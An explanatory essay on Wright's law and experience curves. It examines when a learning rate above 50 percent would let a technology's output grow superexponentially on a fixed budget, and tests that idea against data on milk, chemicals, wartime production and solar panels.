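# Superexponential technological growth on a fixed budget: when cost falls by more than half per doubling

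## The condition: why a 50 percent learning rate is the dividing line

In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. A technology can grow superexponentially on a constant yearly budget if its unit cost falls by more than half every time its cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Each doubling requires twice as many units as the last, but if each unit costs less than half as much, the whole doubling costs less and the same budget pays for it sooner.

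Costs often fall with experience, but rarely by more than half per doubling. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which the vast majority of products became between 5 and 40 percent cheaper per doubling. It also reports that minerals and fossil fuels have mostly shown no significant long-run decline in cost.

### Wright's law

The regularity is named after Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who published a study of airplane costs in 1936. As Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe it, he conjectured that the cost of building a given model of airplane in a given plant falls as a power function of the number built. Wright found that labour cost fell by about 20 percent with each doubling, which engineers call an 80 percent curve because 80 percent of the cost remains. The cost of raw materials fell far more slowly, on a 95 percent curve, as Pueyo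 (2019) points out in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*. Later writers extended the idea from one plant to whole industries and from labour to total cost. By 1968 the consulting firm BCG put the characteristic decline at 20 to 30 percent per doubling, including research, advertising and overhead.

As a formula, Wright's law is

c = c0 × (Q/Q0)^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output, c is the cost of one more unit, and c0 and Q0 are today's values of the two. The exponent b, the experience exponent, sets the steepness. When Q doubles, the formula multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, meaning the percentage by which unit cost falls per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). An exponent of 0.32 corresponds to a learning rate of 20 percent, an exponent of 1 to exactly 50 percent, and an exponent of 1.32 to 60 percent. Notation varies a good deal. *Extension of the fusion power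 plant costing standard* (2026), for instance, has b as a negative number and the learning rate as 1 − 2^b, which comes to the same thing.

Nobody has settled why the pattern holds. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses the name "Wright's law" partly to stay agnostic about the cause. Everything that follows about budgets assumes the stronger, causal reading, that making more units lowers the cost. If cost and output are only correlated, buying more of a technology will not make it cheaper.

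### What a fixed budget buys

Wright's law relates cost to cumulative output, so working out how fast cost falls over time requires an assumption about how much is produced each year. BCG worked through two cases. If yearly production stays flat, the yearly fall in cost shrinks towards zero, because each year's output is a smaller fraction of the cumulative total. If cumulative output grows by a constant percentage each year, cost also falls by a roughly constant percentage. A fixed budget is a third assumption, in which spending stays constant after inflation and production is whatever that money will buy.

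Call the yearly budget B. At a unit cost of c it buys B/c units a year, so cumulative output grows according to

dQ/dt = B/c = (B/c0) × (Q/Q0)^b

Yearly output is therefore proportional to Q^b. Dividing yearly output, B/c, by Q gives the percentage growth rate of cumulative output, g = B/(cQ). Here cQ is the value of all the units ever made, priced at today's unit cost. When b is below 1, unit cost falls more slowly than the number of units rises, so cQ grows and the growth rate falls. When b is above 1, cQ shrinks and the growth rate rises. When b equals 1, both stay constant.

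The exact solutions, with g0 = B/(c0Q0) as the growth rate at the start, are:

- for b below 1, Q = Q0 × [1 + (1 − b) g0 t]^(1/(1−b)), which in the long run is a power of time, t^(1/(1−b));
- for b = 1, Q = Q0 × e^(g0 t), which is ordinary exponential growth;
- for b above 1, Q = Q0 × [1 − (b − 1) g0 t]^(−1/(b−1)), which reaches infinity at the date t = 1/[(b − 1) g0].

Mathematicians call the last case a finite-time singularity.

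Suppose that manufacturers have made 1,000 units of a device, that the next one costs $100, and that buyers together spend $10,000 a year. The budget initially buys 100 units a year, so cumulative output starts out growing at 10 percent a year whatever the learning rate. By the time cumulative output has doubled to 2,000 units, annual growth has dropped to 6.25 percent at a 20 percent learning rate, stayed at 10 percent at a 50 percent rate, and risen to 12.5 percent at a 60 percent rate. Over a century of constant spending, cumulative output multiplies about 21 times at the 20 percent rate and about 22,000 times at the 50 percent rate. At the 60 percent rate, the equation has cumulative output reaching infinity after 31 years.

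The same result can be derived without calculus. Going from 1,000 units to 2,000 takes 1,000 more units, and going from 2,000 to 4,000 takes 2,000 more. Each unit in the second batch costs (1 − learning rate) times as much as the unit at the matching point in the first. The second doubling therefore costs 2 × (1 − learning rate) times as much as the first, and on a fixed budget it takes that many times as long. This doubling-time ratio equals 2^(1−b), where b is the exponent. It stays the same from one doubling to the next, so the doubling times form a geometric series.

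Small differences in the ratio compound quickly. The table covers ten doublings of cumulative output, a 1,024-fold increase, with the first doubling taking one year for every technology.

| Learning rate | Exponent b | Doubling-time ratio | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.6 | 69 years | 182 years |
| 30% | 0.51 | 1.4 | 21 years | 70 years |
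| 40% | 0.74 | 1.2 | 5.2 years | 26 years |
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 60% | 1.32 | 0.8 | 49 days | 4.5 years |
| 70% | 1.74 | 0.6 | 4 days | 2.5 years |

At a 60 percent learning rate, the doubling times in years, 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, add up to 5, so the infinite sequence of doublings ends at year five. At 70 percent it ends at two and a half years, and the tenth doubling comes about five days before that.

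Way and colleagues describe a positive feedback between cost and investment, in which money spent on a technology lowers the price of later purchases. This feedback operates at any learning rate above zero, but on a fixed budget a learning rate of 20 percent, respectable by industrial standards, still makes each doubling take 60 percent longer than the last. Each doubling requires twice as many units as the one before, so doublings take equal time at a learning rate of 50 percent and speed up only above it.

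A technology's age affects how long its first doubling takes, but whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio between successive doubling times. Way and colleagues note that learning becomes negligible when future production is small compared with what already exists. In the fixed-budget equation, this means a low starting growth rate g0 and therefore a long first doubling. A mature product with a 60 percent learning rate would still accelerate, but its first doubling might take fifty years and its second forty. A new product with a 20 percent learning rate can double several times in its first year and look explosive, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

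Real budgets rarely stay fixed, since buyers often spend more in total when the price falls, and growth in spending can shorten doubling times on any learning curve. Assuming a fixed budget removes that effect, so only falling cost can shorten them. A similar condition applies to research, with research effort in place of money and efficiency in place of cost.

### Unlimited output for a finite sum

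Above the threshold, the equation has a consequence that is hard to accept. Adding up the cost of every future unit, from today's cumulative output to infinity, gives a finite total:

c0Q0/(b − 1)

At a learning rate of 60 percent, this is about 3.1 times c0Q0, today's cumulative output valued at today's unit cost. For the device in the example, c0Q0 is $100,000, so about $310,000 would pay for an unlimited number of units. The first doubling costs about $62,000, the next $50,000, the next $40,000, and so on, and the total never exceeds about $310,000. The date of infinity is the date on which cumulative spending, at $10,000 a year, reaches that total. A larger budget brings the date forward but doesn't change the total.

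When b is 1 or less, no such limit exists. On a 50 percent curve, every doubling costs the same as the last, so the total cost grows without bound as the doublings continue.

The first fifteen doublings, a roughly 33,000-fold increase, take thirty years, and the infinitely many that remain have to fit into the next thirteen months. By then the unit cost has dropped from $100 to about a hundredth of a cent, and it has to keep falling toward zero. No physical product can do this, because each unit contains some material and takes some energy to make. Pueyo argues from thermodynamics that the usable energy consumed by any economic action can never reach zero. He therefore adds a floor to Wright's formula, a part of the cost that no amount of experience removes.

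If unit cost has a floor of f, a fixed budget can never buy more than B/f units a year, so long-run growth is at best linear. The acceleration stops well before purchases reach that limit. The growth rate is B/(cQ), which rises only while cQ falls, and cQ stops falling when the unit cost reaches f × b/(b − 1). At a learning rate of 60 percent, that is 4.1 times the floor. If the $100 device has a floor of just $1, its growth rate peaks at a unit cost of about $4, after fewer than four doublings. The equation without a floor reaches its singularity after thirty-one years, but it stops describing the device long before then.

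The infinity is therefore a sign that the equation must fail at some point, but it doesn't show when. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which studies AI systems that speed up AI research, uses the term "singular growth" for any path that becomes infinite at a finite date. The paper also reports an objection from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Kurzweil preferred an equation in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the growing quantity. In terms of costs, his equation describes a technology whose learning rate starts above 50 percent and falls towards that level without reaching it. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but output never becomes infinite at a finite date, and producing unlimited output would require unlimited spending.

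So growth can be superexponential without reaching a finite-time singularity. The singularity comes from assuming that b stays above 1 by a fixed margin forever, which is a much stronger claim than that b is above 1 now. Many writers on learning curves avoid the question by assuming that b is below 1. Pueyo does so because most published measurements support it, and he mentions that others have made it part of the definition of Wright's law.

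### Unit cost and average cost

So far, c has been the cost of the next unit. A second version of the learning curve uses the cumulative average cost, which is total spending since the first unit divided by the number of units made. Wright may well have meant this version. Ahern and Ritschel (2025), writing on defence budgets, report his finding as a constant percentage fall in the cumulative average cost. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a thesis from the 1960s, describes his finding the same way.

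The two versions are easy to confuse because they share a formula. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, a page of guidance from the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example of a 90 percent curve in which the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each. The average falls to $90 for the first 20 units and $81 for the first 40. Total spending rises from $1,000 to $1,800 to $3,240, so the second ten units cost $800, or an average of $80 each.

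With a 50 percent curve instead of the 90 percent one, the first 20 units average $50. They cost $1,000 in total, the same as the first ten, so the second ten are free. With a 40 percent curve, which is a learning rate of 60 percent, the first 20 units average $40 and cost $800 in total, so the second ten would have to cost negative $200. In the average-cost version, total spending is proportional to Q^(1−b), which is constant at b = 1 and falls as output grows when b is larger.

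This follows from a rule in accounting. The management accountant James R. Martin shows that each doubling multiplies the cumulative total cost by twice the curve percentage, which is 160 percent on an 80 percent curve and so, by the same rule, 100 percent on a 50 percent curve. Achievable's *Learning curve introduction*, a study text for an accounting exam, concludes that a learning curve percentage must lie strictly between 50 and 100. An exam-preparation site is a modest authority, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

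This restriction applies only to cumulative averages, so superexponential growth is still possible. A unit-cost curve with b above 1 requires units to keep getting cheaper, but never requires a free unit or a refund. Suppose that unit costs follow a 60 percent learning rate from the first unit onwards. Total spending then approaches a finite limit, and the cumulative average, which is total spending divided by Q, comes closer and closer to halving with each doubling of Q. The same happens at a unit learning rate of 70 or 80 percent, so a plot of the cumulative average will show a learning rate that settles at 50 percent in all these cases. If a set of cumulative averages shows a sustained learning rate above 50 percent, the data contain a mistake or record something other than cost.

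For ordinary technologies, it matters little whether the power law describes the average cost or the cost of the next unit. When b is below 1 and the average follows the power law, the next unit costs (1 − b) times the average, so both costs fall at the same rate. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the next unit costs about 68 percent of the average. When b is 0.9, it costs only 10 percent of the average, and the two versions lead to very different estimates of what the next thousand units will cost.

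ICEAA's *Learning Curve* (2016), training material for professional cost estimators, tells them to use one version throughout an estimate. Published figures do not always make clear which version they use. The fusion costing standard defines its cost variable as "average unit cost", which could mean the average since the first unit or the average within a batch. BCG's *The Experience Curve* separates the two ideas but loosely describes unit cost as the rate of change in the ratio of total expenditure to total output, when strictly it is the rate at which total expenditure rises with output. Lafond and colleagues explain that their unit costs generally come from dividing the total cost of a year or a batch by its production. This is close to the unit version, and the 50 percent threshold applies to this kind of figure.

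### Sahal's identity

Many technologies get cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each year. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) treats this as a generalised form of Moore's law, the rule of thumb about the steady improvement of computer chips. It notes that Moore's law and Wright's law can both hold for a technology if its cumulative output grows exponentially.

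The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Let cumulative output grow at a steady rate g, so that Q is proportional to e^(gt), and let unit cost fall at a steady rate m, so that c is proportional to e^(−mt). Eliminating time from the two expressions leaves c proportional to Q^(−m/g). This is Wright's law with

b = m/g

The experience exponent, b, equals the yearly rate of cost decline divided by the yearly growth rate of cumulative output. Equivalently, it is the time cumulative output takes to double divided by the time cost takes to halve. If cumulative output doubles every two years and cost halves every four, b is 0.5. A technology is at the threshold when its cost halves in the same time that its cumulative output doubles.

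Lafond and colleagues checked the identity on 51 products and technologies by estimating the three quantities separately, and found that it held well. Two of their energy technologies show how much the exponent depends on the denominator, the growth rate of cumulative output. Costs fell at similar rates, 4.9 percent a year for geothermal electricity and 3.8 percent for wind turbines, but cumulative output grew only 5.2 percent a year for geothermal electricity, against 35.7 percent for wind turbines. The fitted exponents are 0.91 for geothermal electricity and 0.07 for wind turbines, which correspond to learning rates of about 47 and 5 percent. The wind turbine exponent differs from the plain ratio of 0.11 because the identity is exact only for steady growth, and turbine output grew unevenly. Geothermal electricity is near the threshold more because its output grew slowly than because its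 cost fell quickly.

If production grows at rate g while unit cost falls at rate m, yearly spending grows at g − m, which by the identity equals g(1 − b). Pueyo derives the same expression for the growth of resource use. Spending stays constant only if b = 1, so any technology with a lower exponent that kept growing exponentially did so on a rising budget, unless something other than its own output was also lowering its cost.

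Pueyo, following the economist William Nordhaus, allows for that exception by multiplying Wright's formula by e^(−ht), where h is the rate at which cost would fall over time regardless of the technology's own output. This fall comes from outside progress, such as better materials, cheaper computers and discoveries in other fields. On a fixed budget, outside progress keeps doublings from lengthening forever when b is below 1. The technology's growth rate settles at h/(1 − b), which is 1.5 percent a year for an 80 percent curve and an h of 1 percent a year. If growth starts below that rate, doublings may shorten at first, but their length then levels off and growth becomes exponential.

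Outside progress also distorts the measurement of b. When both learning and outside progress lower cost, the yearly fall is m = bg + h, and dividing by g gives an apparent exponent of b + h/g. If growth is steady, data on cost and output alone cannot separate the two terms. Consistent with this, Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better than forecasts from a simple time trend. The second term is small when output grows quickly, but it can be the larger of the two when output grows slowly. Nordhaus's typical figure for h, from US data, is about 1 percent a year. If cumulative output also grows at 1 percent a year, h/g equals 1, and a product whose own production has not lowered its cost at all will appear to be exactly at the threshold.

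## Milk, cars and chemicals: measured slopes above the threshold that mislead

Lafond and colleagues fitted experience exponents to 51 products and technologies, and seven came out above the threshold of 1: milk, cars and five industrial chemicals. Taken at face value, those exponents mean that a fixed budget would buy each doubling of output faster than the last, which nobody expects of milk. Milk's exponent is high because its output grew very slowly while other factors lowered its cost. Modest progress from such factors could also explain most of the other six.

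### Seven products out of 51

Most of the figures come from a database that Bela Nagy and collaborators at the Santa Fe Institute built from experience curves in earlier publications. Much of it is data on chemicals from a 1972 BCG collection. Lafond and colleagues used only technologies with a significant rate of improvement, and they warn that the collection is not a representative sample. Where they had no cost data, they used prices, which fall faster than costs when profit margins shrink and more slowly when margins widen.

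The table lists the seven products. The last column, calculated from the others, is the number of times cumulative output doubled over the period of the data.

| Product | Years of data | Yearly fall in cost measure | Yearly growth of cumulative output | Exponent b | Learning rate | Doublings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 21 | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.83 | 86% | 0.8 |
| Milk | 78 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.59 | 83% | 0.8 |
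| Isopropyl alcohol | 9 | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.68 | 69% | 0.3 |
| Neoprene rubber | 13 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.45 | 63% | 0.3 |
| Phthalic anhydride | 18 | 7.6% | 5.8% | 1.20 | 56% | 1.4 |
| Titanium dioxide | 9 | 3.7% | 3.1% | 1.19 | 56% | 0.4 |
| Sodium | 16 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.18 | 56% | 0.3 |

All seven grew slowly. No product whose cumulative output grew faster than 6 percent a year has an exponent above 1, although about half of the full dataset grew by more than 12 percent a year. But slow growth does not guarantee a high exponent. Carbon black grew at 4.6 percent a year and has an exponent of only 0.28, because its cost hardly fell.

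Only the data for phthalic anhydride cover a whole doubling. Over the nine years of data for isopropyl alcohol, cumulative output rose by about 20 percent and cost fell by about 27 percent. The 69 percent learning rate comes from extending that relationship to a full doubling.

With so little growth in the data, ordinary fluctuations in cost strongly affect the measured exponents. For sodium, titanium dioxide and phthalic anhydride, the scatter in the yearly figures implies a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of between 0.5 and 0.65, so their exponents of about 1.2 cannot be distinguished from 1.

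### Why milk comes out so steep

Chance is a poor explanation for milk's slope, which is based on 78 years of data. In that time, milk's cost measure fell by nearly 80 percent while its estimated cumulative output rose by only about 70 percent. By Sahal's identity, the rounded rates in the table give an exponent of 2.0/0.7, or about 2.9. The fitted exponent is 2.59, and rounding accounts for nearly all of the difference.

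The growth rate in the denominator depends heavily on an estimate of how much milk farmers had produced before the data begin. Lafond and colleagues estimate this by dividing the first year's production by the yearly growth rate of production, which would be exactly right if production had always grown at that rate. For a product whose output grows 30 percent a year, the formula adds a little over three years' worth of production. Milk production grew about 0.8 percent a year, so the formula adds about 125 years' worth, and each new year then raises the total by less than 1 percent.

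If the count had started from zero, cumulative output would have grown about 108-fold over the 78 years. The same fall in cost would then have implied an exponent of about 0.33, or a learning rate of 20 percent, which is what Wright found for aircraft labour. Lafond and colleagues attribute milk's large exponent to its slow growth and the resulting correction, and they concede that such a correction "may be meaningful or not".

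Starting from zero would hardly be better, since people had been producing milk for thousands of years. The size of the correction is uncertain, but the total really was large and grew slowly. The exponent is misleading because of the assumption that this slow growth caused the whole fall in cost.

The exponents for milk and cars also don't describe how many units a sum of money would buy. For both, the dataset uses a measure of performance instead of cost, and for cars it measures experience by the distance driven.

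### Outside progress and the effect of demand

If outside progress lowers cost at a rate h while cumulative output grows at a rate g, it adds h/g to the fitted exponent. The exponent is therefore inflated most for products whose cumulative output grows slowly. For six of the seven products, outside progress of less than 2 percent a year would be enough to put the true exponent below 1, and for cars it would take about 5 percent.

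Independent evidence suggests that such progress is common. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) discusses earlier work that compared performance with patenting across 30 technologies. Performance kept improving exponentially even where the number of patents, a rough measure of effort, did not grow exponentially.

Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, adds that causation also runs from cost to output, because people buy more of a product when its price falls. His model has two equations:

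m = h + bg

g = εm + z

Here m is the yearly fall in cost, which he assumes buyers see as an equal fall in price. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in purchases for each 1 percent fall in price, and z is the rate at which purchases would grow if the price stayed the same. Solving the two equations and dividing m by g gives the exponent that a researcher would measure:

apparent exponent = (h + bz)/(z + εh)

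Nordhaus works through an industry with an elasticity of 1, underlying demand growth of 4 percent a year and outside progress of 1 percent a year. If the industry learns nothing from its own production, b is 0. Its cost still falls by 1 percent a year, and its output grows by 5 percent, with one of those percentage points coming from the falling price. The apparent exponent is therefore 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13 percent, all of it spurious. If the true b is 0.25, the apparent exponent is 0.4, so a true learning rate of 16 percent looks like 24 percent.

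When outside progress is above zero, the bias is upward if ε times b is less than 1. (Nordhaus's text reverses this inequality, but his formula and both examples give the direction stated here.) The bias is zero only when there is no outside progress. Removing it requires good estimates of h, ε and z, which researchers seldom have.

Nordhaus also fitted exponents to 34 major US industries, using data that mostly started in 1947 and ran to 2007. He measured the fall in cost by comparing each industry's prices with hourly earnings. Without allowing for outside progress, he found an average exponent of 2.10 and a median of 1.16, with one industry as high as 10.1. Only four industries fell between 0 and 0.5, the range he considers plausible. At least half were above the threshold, so if the exponents were real, superexponential growth on a fixed budget would be normal in American industry.

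Adding a time trend to the regression made matters worse in Nordhaus's data, although the trend is supposed to absorb outside progress so that the exponent measures learning alone. For US business as a whole, the exponent was 0.28 without the trend and 2.15 with it. Across the 34 industries, the exponents with and without a trend were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.009.

The remedy fails because cumulative output is close to a time trend. Adding up many years of production smooths out the good and bad years, as Lafond and colleagues show mathematically. For all seven products in the table, the yearly growth of estimated cumulative output varied by 0.6 percentage points or less around its average. When cumulative output rises this steadily over time, the regression cannot separate its effect from that of time.

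### What a fixed budget would do

Whether learning or outside progress caused the fall in cost makes little difference to a description of the past, but it changes what a fixed budget would buy. When production grows steadily, an exponent above 1 means that total spending shrank. Production of isopropyl alcohol grew by about 2.2 percent a year while its unit cost fell by 3.9 percent, which implies that yearly spending fell by about 1.7 percent. A budget held constant from then on would have bought more than the market did.

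How much more depends on the true exponent. The table compares two explanations of the same past data for isopropyl alcohol, with the budget fixed from the point when cumulative output is growing by 2.3 percent a year. Either learning caused the whole fall in cost, or the product has an ordinary learning rate of 20 percent and outside progress of 3.2 percent a year caused the rest.

| Doubling of cumulative output | b = 1.68, no outside progress | b = 0.32, outside progress of 3.2% a year |
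|---|---|---|
| First | 24 years | 25 years |
| Second | 15 years | 20 years |
| Third | 9 years | 18 years |
| Fourth | 6 years | 17 years |
| Fifth | 4 years | 16 years |
| Eventually | infinite output after 64 years | 15 years per doubling |

The first doubling takes almost the same time in both cases, so even a quarter of a century of observation on a fixed budget would barely distinguish them. After 64 years, cumulative output has become infinite under the first equation but has risen about eightfold under the second.

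Doublings also shorten in the second case, but only until growth settles at h/(1 − b), about 4.7 percent a year here. Cost then falls at the same rate as cumulative output grows, so fitting Wright's law to the data would give an exponent of 1, whatever the true value below 1. Nordhaus's formula gives the same answer, since a fixed budget corresponds to a demand elasticity of 1 and no underlying growth in demand. A technology with weak learning could therefore appear to be at the threshold even if its budget was truly fixed.

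### What published surveys have found

Most published exponents are nowhere near 1. Pueyo reviewed several collections:

- 108 estimates for individual firms, from Dutton and Thomas, with an average of about one third;
- 62 estimates for whole industries, from Nagy and colleagues, with averages between 0.27 and 0.47 depending on the sector;
- 331 estimates reviewed by Weiss and colleagues, covering 132 energy supply technologies, 75 energy demand technologies and 124 other manufacturing processes.

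Every exponent in these collections is below 1. This seems to conflict with the seven exceptions, since Nagy's dataset is very close to the one that Lafond and colleagues used. A likely reason for the difference is that few experience-curve studies correct for earlier output, a correction that raises the exponents of slow-growing products. Without it, cumulative output seems to grow faster than it did, which biases the exponent downward. The surveys' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for exponents below 1 than it looks, although outside progress biases the same estimates upward.

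One large collection has many exponents above 1. Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew (2017), in *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of “learning by doing”*, compared the price of each product with the quantity each firm had made, using data on Indian manufacturers from 1988 to 2012. Their average exponent, in the sign convention used here, is 1.60, with a standard deviation of 1.35. Output from before the data began cannot explain this, because they dropped 343 products that were already present in the first year. Prices are also not an obviously bad stand-in for costs, since price and unit cost moved almost one for one among single-product firms, where they could check.

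Pueyo nevertheless discounts these estimates. They describe single firms in an economy that was catching up with others, so much of the fall in cost probably came from adopting techniques already in use elsewhere. These gains come from progress made outside the firm, and they slow once the firm has caught up. Such rates are therefore a poor guide to how fast an industry at the technological frontier can cut its costs.

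His other reason is that many of the Indian exponents are negative, meaning that prices rose as firms gained experience. Dosi and colleagues print coefficients for 25 products, 12 of which became more expensive. They suspect that firms were making better products, and they found that rising prices were more common where firms spent more on research. If changes in quality can make prices rise with experience, the same data are a poor guide to how steep the learning curve is for products whose prices fell. Pueyo's objections seem to me good reasons to set the Indian figures aside, but they do not establish what the true exponents were.

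### Evidence from wartime production

To separate learning from outside progress, researchers need output that speeds up and slows down for reasons unrelated to cost. American arms production in the Second World War comes close to meeting this condition. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required and treated price as secondary, and their orders surged, levelled off and then fell. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected three datasets from this period.

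One example is an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Monthly production peaked at 400 that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously. Cumulative output therefore tracked the fall in hours per vehicle better than the rate of production did.

The table gives their main estimates, first without a time trend and then with one. The last column is the share of the fall in cost they attribute to the trend.

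| Measure | Coverage | b without trend | b with trend | Learning rate with trend | Share due to trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.25 | 0.22 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost | 523 military products | 0.10 | 0.06 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | 0.19 | 0.11 | 7% | 54% |

Adding the trend no longer produces wild results, but it still lowers the exponent in all three cases, as Nordhaus's argument predicts. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the journal version, again concludes that experience and outside progress contributed about equally. With the trend included, even the highest of the three exponents is less than a quarter of what superexponential growth on a fixed budget would require.

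The estimates also have weaknesses. Lafond and colleagues had to estimate prewar output, and under different assumptions the trend often accounted for more of the fall in costs, although no plausible assumption raised its share above about 70 percent. The effect of experience on contract prices disappeared when they let each branch have its own trend. They had no product-level data on research spending, which grew quickly during the war and may also have lowered costs.

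Earlier studies of single products disagree about how much experience mattered. As Lafond and colleagues recount, Thompson (2001) found that new capital equipment explained most of the productivity gains in building Liberty cargo ships, which others had attributed to learning. Mishina (1999) found that productivity at the Boeing plant making B-17 bombers stopped rising when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car.

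Wartime factories also mostly mass-produced fixed designs, so the wartime data cannot rule out a higher exponent for technologies that are redesigned many times.

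## Solar panels: fast growth paid for by larger budgets

Solar panels have become cheap through decades of exponential growth, with a learning rate of only about half the 50 percent threshold. In the dataset of 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues used, solar modules (the panels themselves, without wiring, inverters or installation) have an experience exponent of 0.38, which is a learning rate of about 23 percent. On a fixed budget, each doubling would have taken longer than the last, but growth stayed exponential because buyers spent more every year.

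Over the dataset's 41 years, solar panel production grew by 0.315 a year in natural logarithms, or about 37 percent, while price fell by 0.121, or about 11 percent. Spending is price times quantity, so it grew by about 0.194 a year, or 21 percent. At these rates, yearly production grows about 300,000-fold in forty years. The fall in price accounts for a factor of 126, and the rise in spending for a factor of about 2,300.

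### What a growing budget buys

Suppose that the yearly budget B grows at a steady rate s. The growth rate of cumulative output is still g = B/(cQ). The budget grows at rate s, while cQ, which is proportional to Q^(1−b), grows at (1 − b)g. The growth rate therefore changes according to

dg/dt = g × [s − (1 − b)g]

If b is below 1, the bracket is positive when growth is slow and negative when it is fast. Growth settles where the bracket is zero, at

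g = s/(1 − b)

In the long run, cumulative output grows exponentially at the budget's growth rate multiplied by 1/(1 − b), where b is the learning exponent. This multiplier is about 1.5 at a learning rate of 20 percent, 1.6 for solar modules and 10 at an exponent of 0.9. When b is 1 or more, the growth rate has no limit, and any steady increase in the budget makes growth superexponential.

Outside progress at a rate h has the same effect as the budget growing faster by h, so if the budget grows at rate s, growth settles at (s + h)/(1 − b).

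For solar modules, the formula without outside progress gives 0.194/0.62, or 0.313 a year, close to the measured growth of cumulative output, g, of 0.318. Sahal's identity nearly guarantees this match, because if m is the yearly fall in price, then b = m/g and s = g − m, so s/(1 − b) must equal g. The match therefore doesn't show that learning caused the fall in price. A true exponent of 0.2 with outside progress of 0.057 a year would give 0.314, which fits just as well.

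Other technologies have followed the same pattern. The Santa Fe Institute describes a comparison of 62 technologies in which production of a wide range of products grew exponentially, although few technologies have exponents near 1.

### Freezing the budget

If buyers had held spending at its level in the first year of the solar data, and only learning had lowered the price, each doubling of cumulative output would have taken about 1.54 times as long as the one before. After forty years, cumulative output would have risen about 34-fold instead of about 330,000-fold, and the price would have fallen by about three quarters instead of 99 percent.

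Solar shipments could still grow considerably if spending were frozen at today's much higher level. The ITRPV (2026), an annual technology roadmap by solar companies and research institutes, puts module shipments in 2025 at 706 gigawatts and cumulative shipments at 3,178 gigawatts. At the year-end price of $0.09 per watt, a year's shipments cost about $64 billion. If buyers spent that amount every year, cumulative shipments would initially grow at 22 percent a year.

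What happens next depends on why prices fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report that module costs have fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990. They regard the choice between Wright's law and a simple time trend as an open question, and note that some researchers strongly prefer the time trend. The table shows the two extremes, in which the whole fall in price comes either from learning with an exponent of 0.38 or from outside progress of 0.121 a year.

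| Doubling of cumulative output after 2025 | Learning only | Outside progress only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 years | 3.6 years |
| Second | 6.0 years | 4.4 years |
| Third | 9.2 years | 5.0 years |
| Fourth | 14.2 years | 5.3 years |
| Fifth | 21.7 years | 5.5 years |
| All five | 55 years | 24 years |

Doubling times lengthen in both columns, although with outside progress they level off at 5.7 years. Both columns show slow growth compared with solar's actual record. According to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report*, cumulative installations grew about 27 percent a year between 2014 and 2024, which is a doubling every 2.9 years.

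The difference between the columns matters for energy planning. The ITRPV discusses a scenario with 63.4 terawatts of installed solar power in 2050. On the frozen budget, cumulative shipments would pass that figure around 2065 if learning explains everything, and around 2046 if outside progress does. (Installed capacity would lag behind, since some panels wear out or sit in warehouses.)

Modules are only part of the cost of a solar plant. Baumgärtner and Farmer put them at about $260 per kilowatt in 2023, against $300 to $900 for everything else needed to build the plant. But those other costs have also fallen by about 12 percent a year, so including them would reduce the capacity a solar budget buys without much changing how the growth rate of that capacity changes over time.

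Solar panel shipments were almost flat in 2025, at 706 gigawatts against 703 the year before, so cumulative shipments grew more slowly. The ITRPV figures imply that cumulative shipments grew by about 40 percent in 2024 and 29 percent in 2025, and another flat year would bring growth down to 22 percent.

Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current exponential rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so a longer slowdown in deployment must begin before then. If Wright's law holds, slower deployment also makes costs fall more slowly. They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the time trend continues, but $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment.

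### When falling prices raise the budget

Spending can also grow because the technology gets cheaper. Suppose that purchases vary as price^(−ε), where ε is the price elasticity of demand, and that price follows Wright's law. Then

dQ/dt is proportional to Q^(bε)

This is the fixed-budget equation with bε in place of b. Each doubling takes 2^(1−bε) times as long as the last, so growth is superexponential when bε exceeds 1. When ε = 1, purchases rise just enough to offset the fall in price, and spending stays constant. With solar's exponent of 0.38, growth would be superexponential if the elasticity ε were above about 2.6.

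Such growth would not meet the fixed-budget condition, because yearly spending is proportional to Q^(b(ε−1)), which rises with output whenever ε is above 1. With an elasticity of 3, each doubling of solar output would take about 9 percent less time than the last, but yearly spending would rise by 69 percent per doubling. Ten doublings would raise yearly spending on modules from $64 billion to about $12 trillion. Well before that, buyers would run short of money or of uses for more panels, and the elasticity would fall.

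Elastic demand makes buyers pay for the next doubling of output sooner, but doesn't change what it costs. With an exponent of 0.38, each doubling costs 1.54 times as much as the last, so unlimited output would cost an unlimited sum. With an exponent above the threshold of 1, the sum would be finite.

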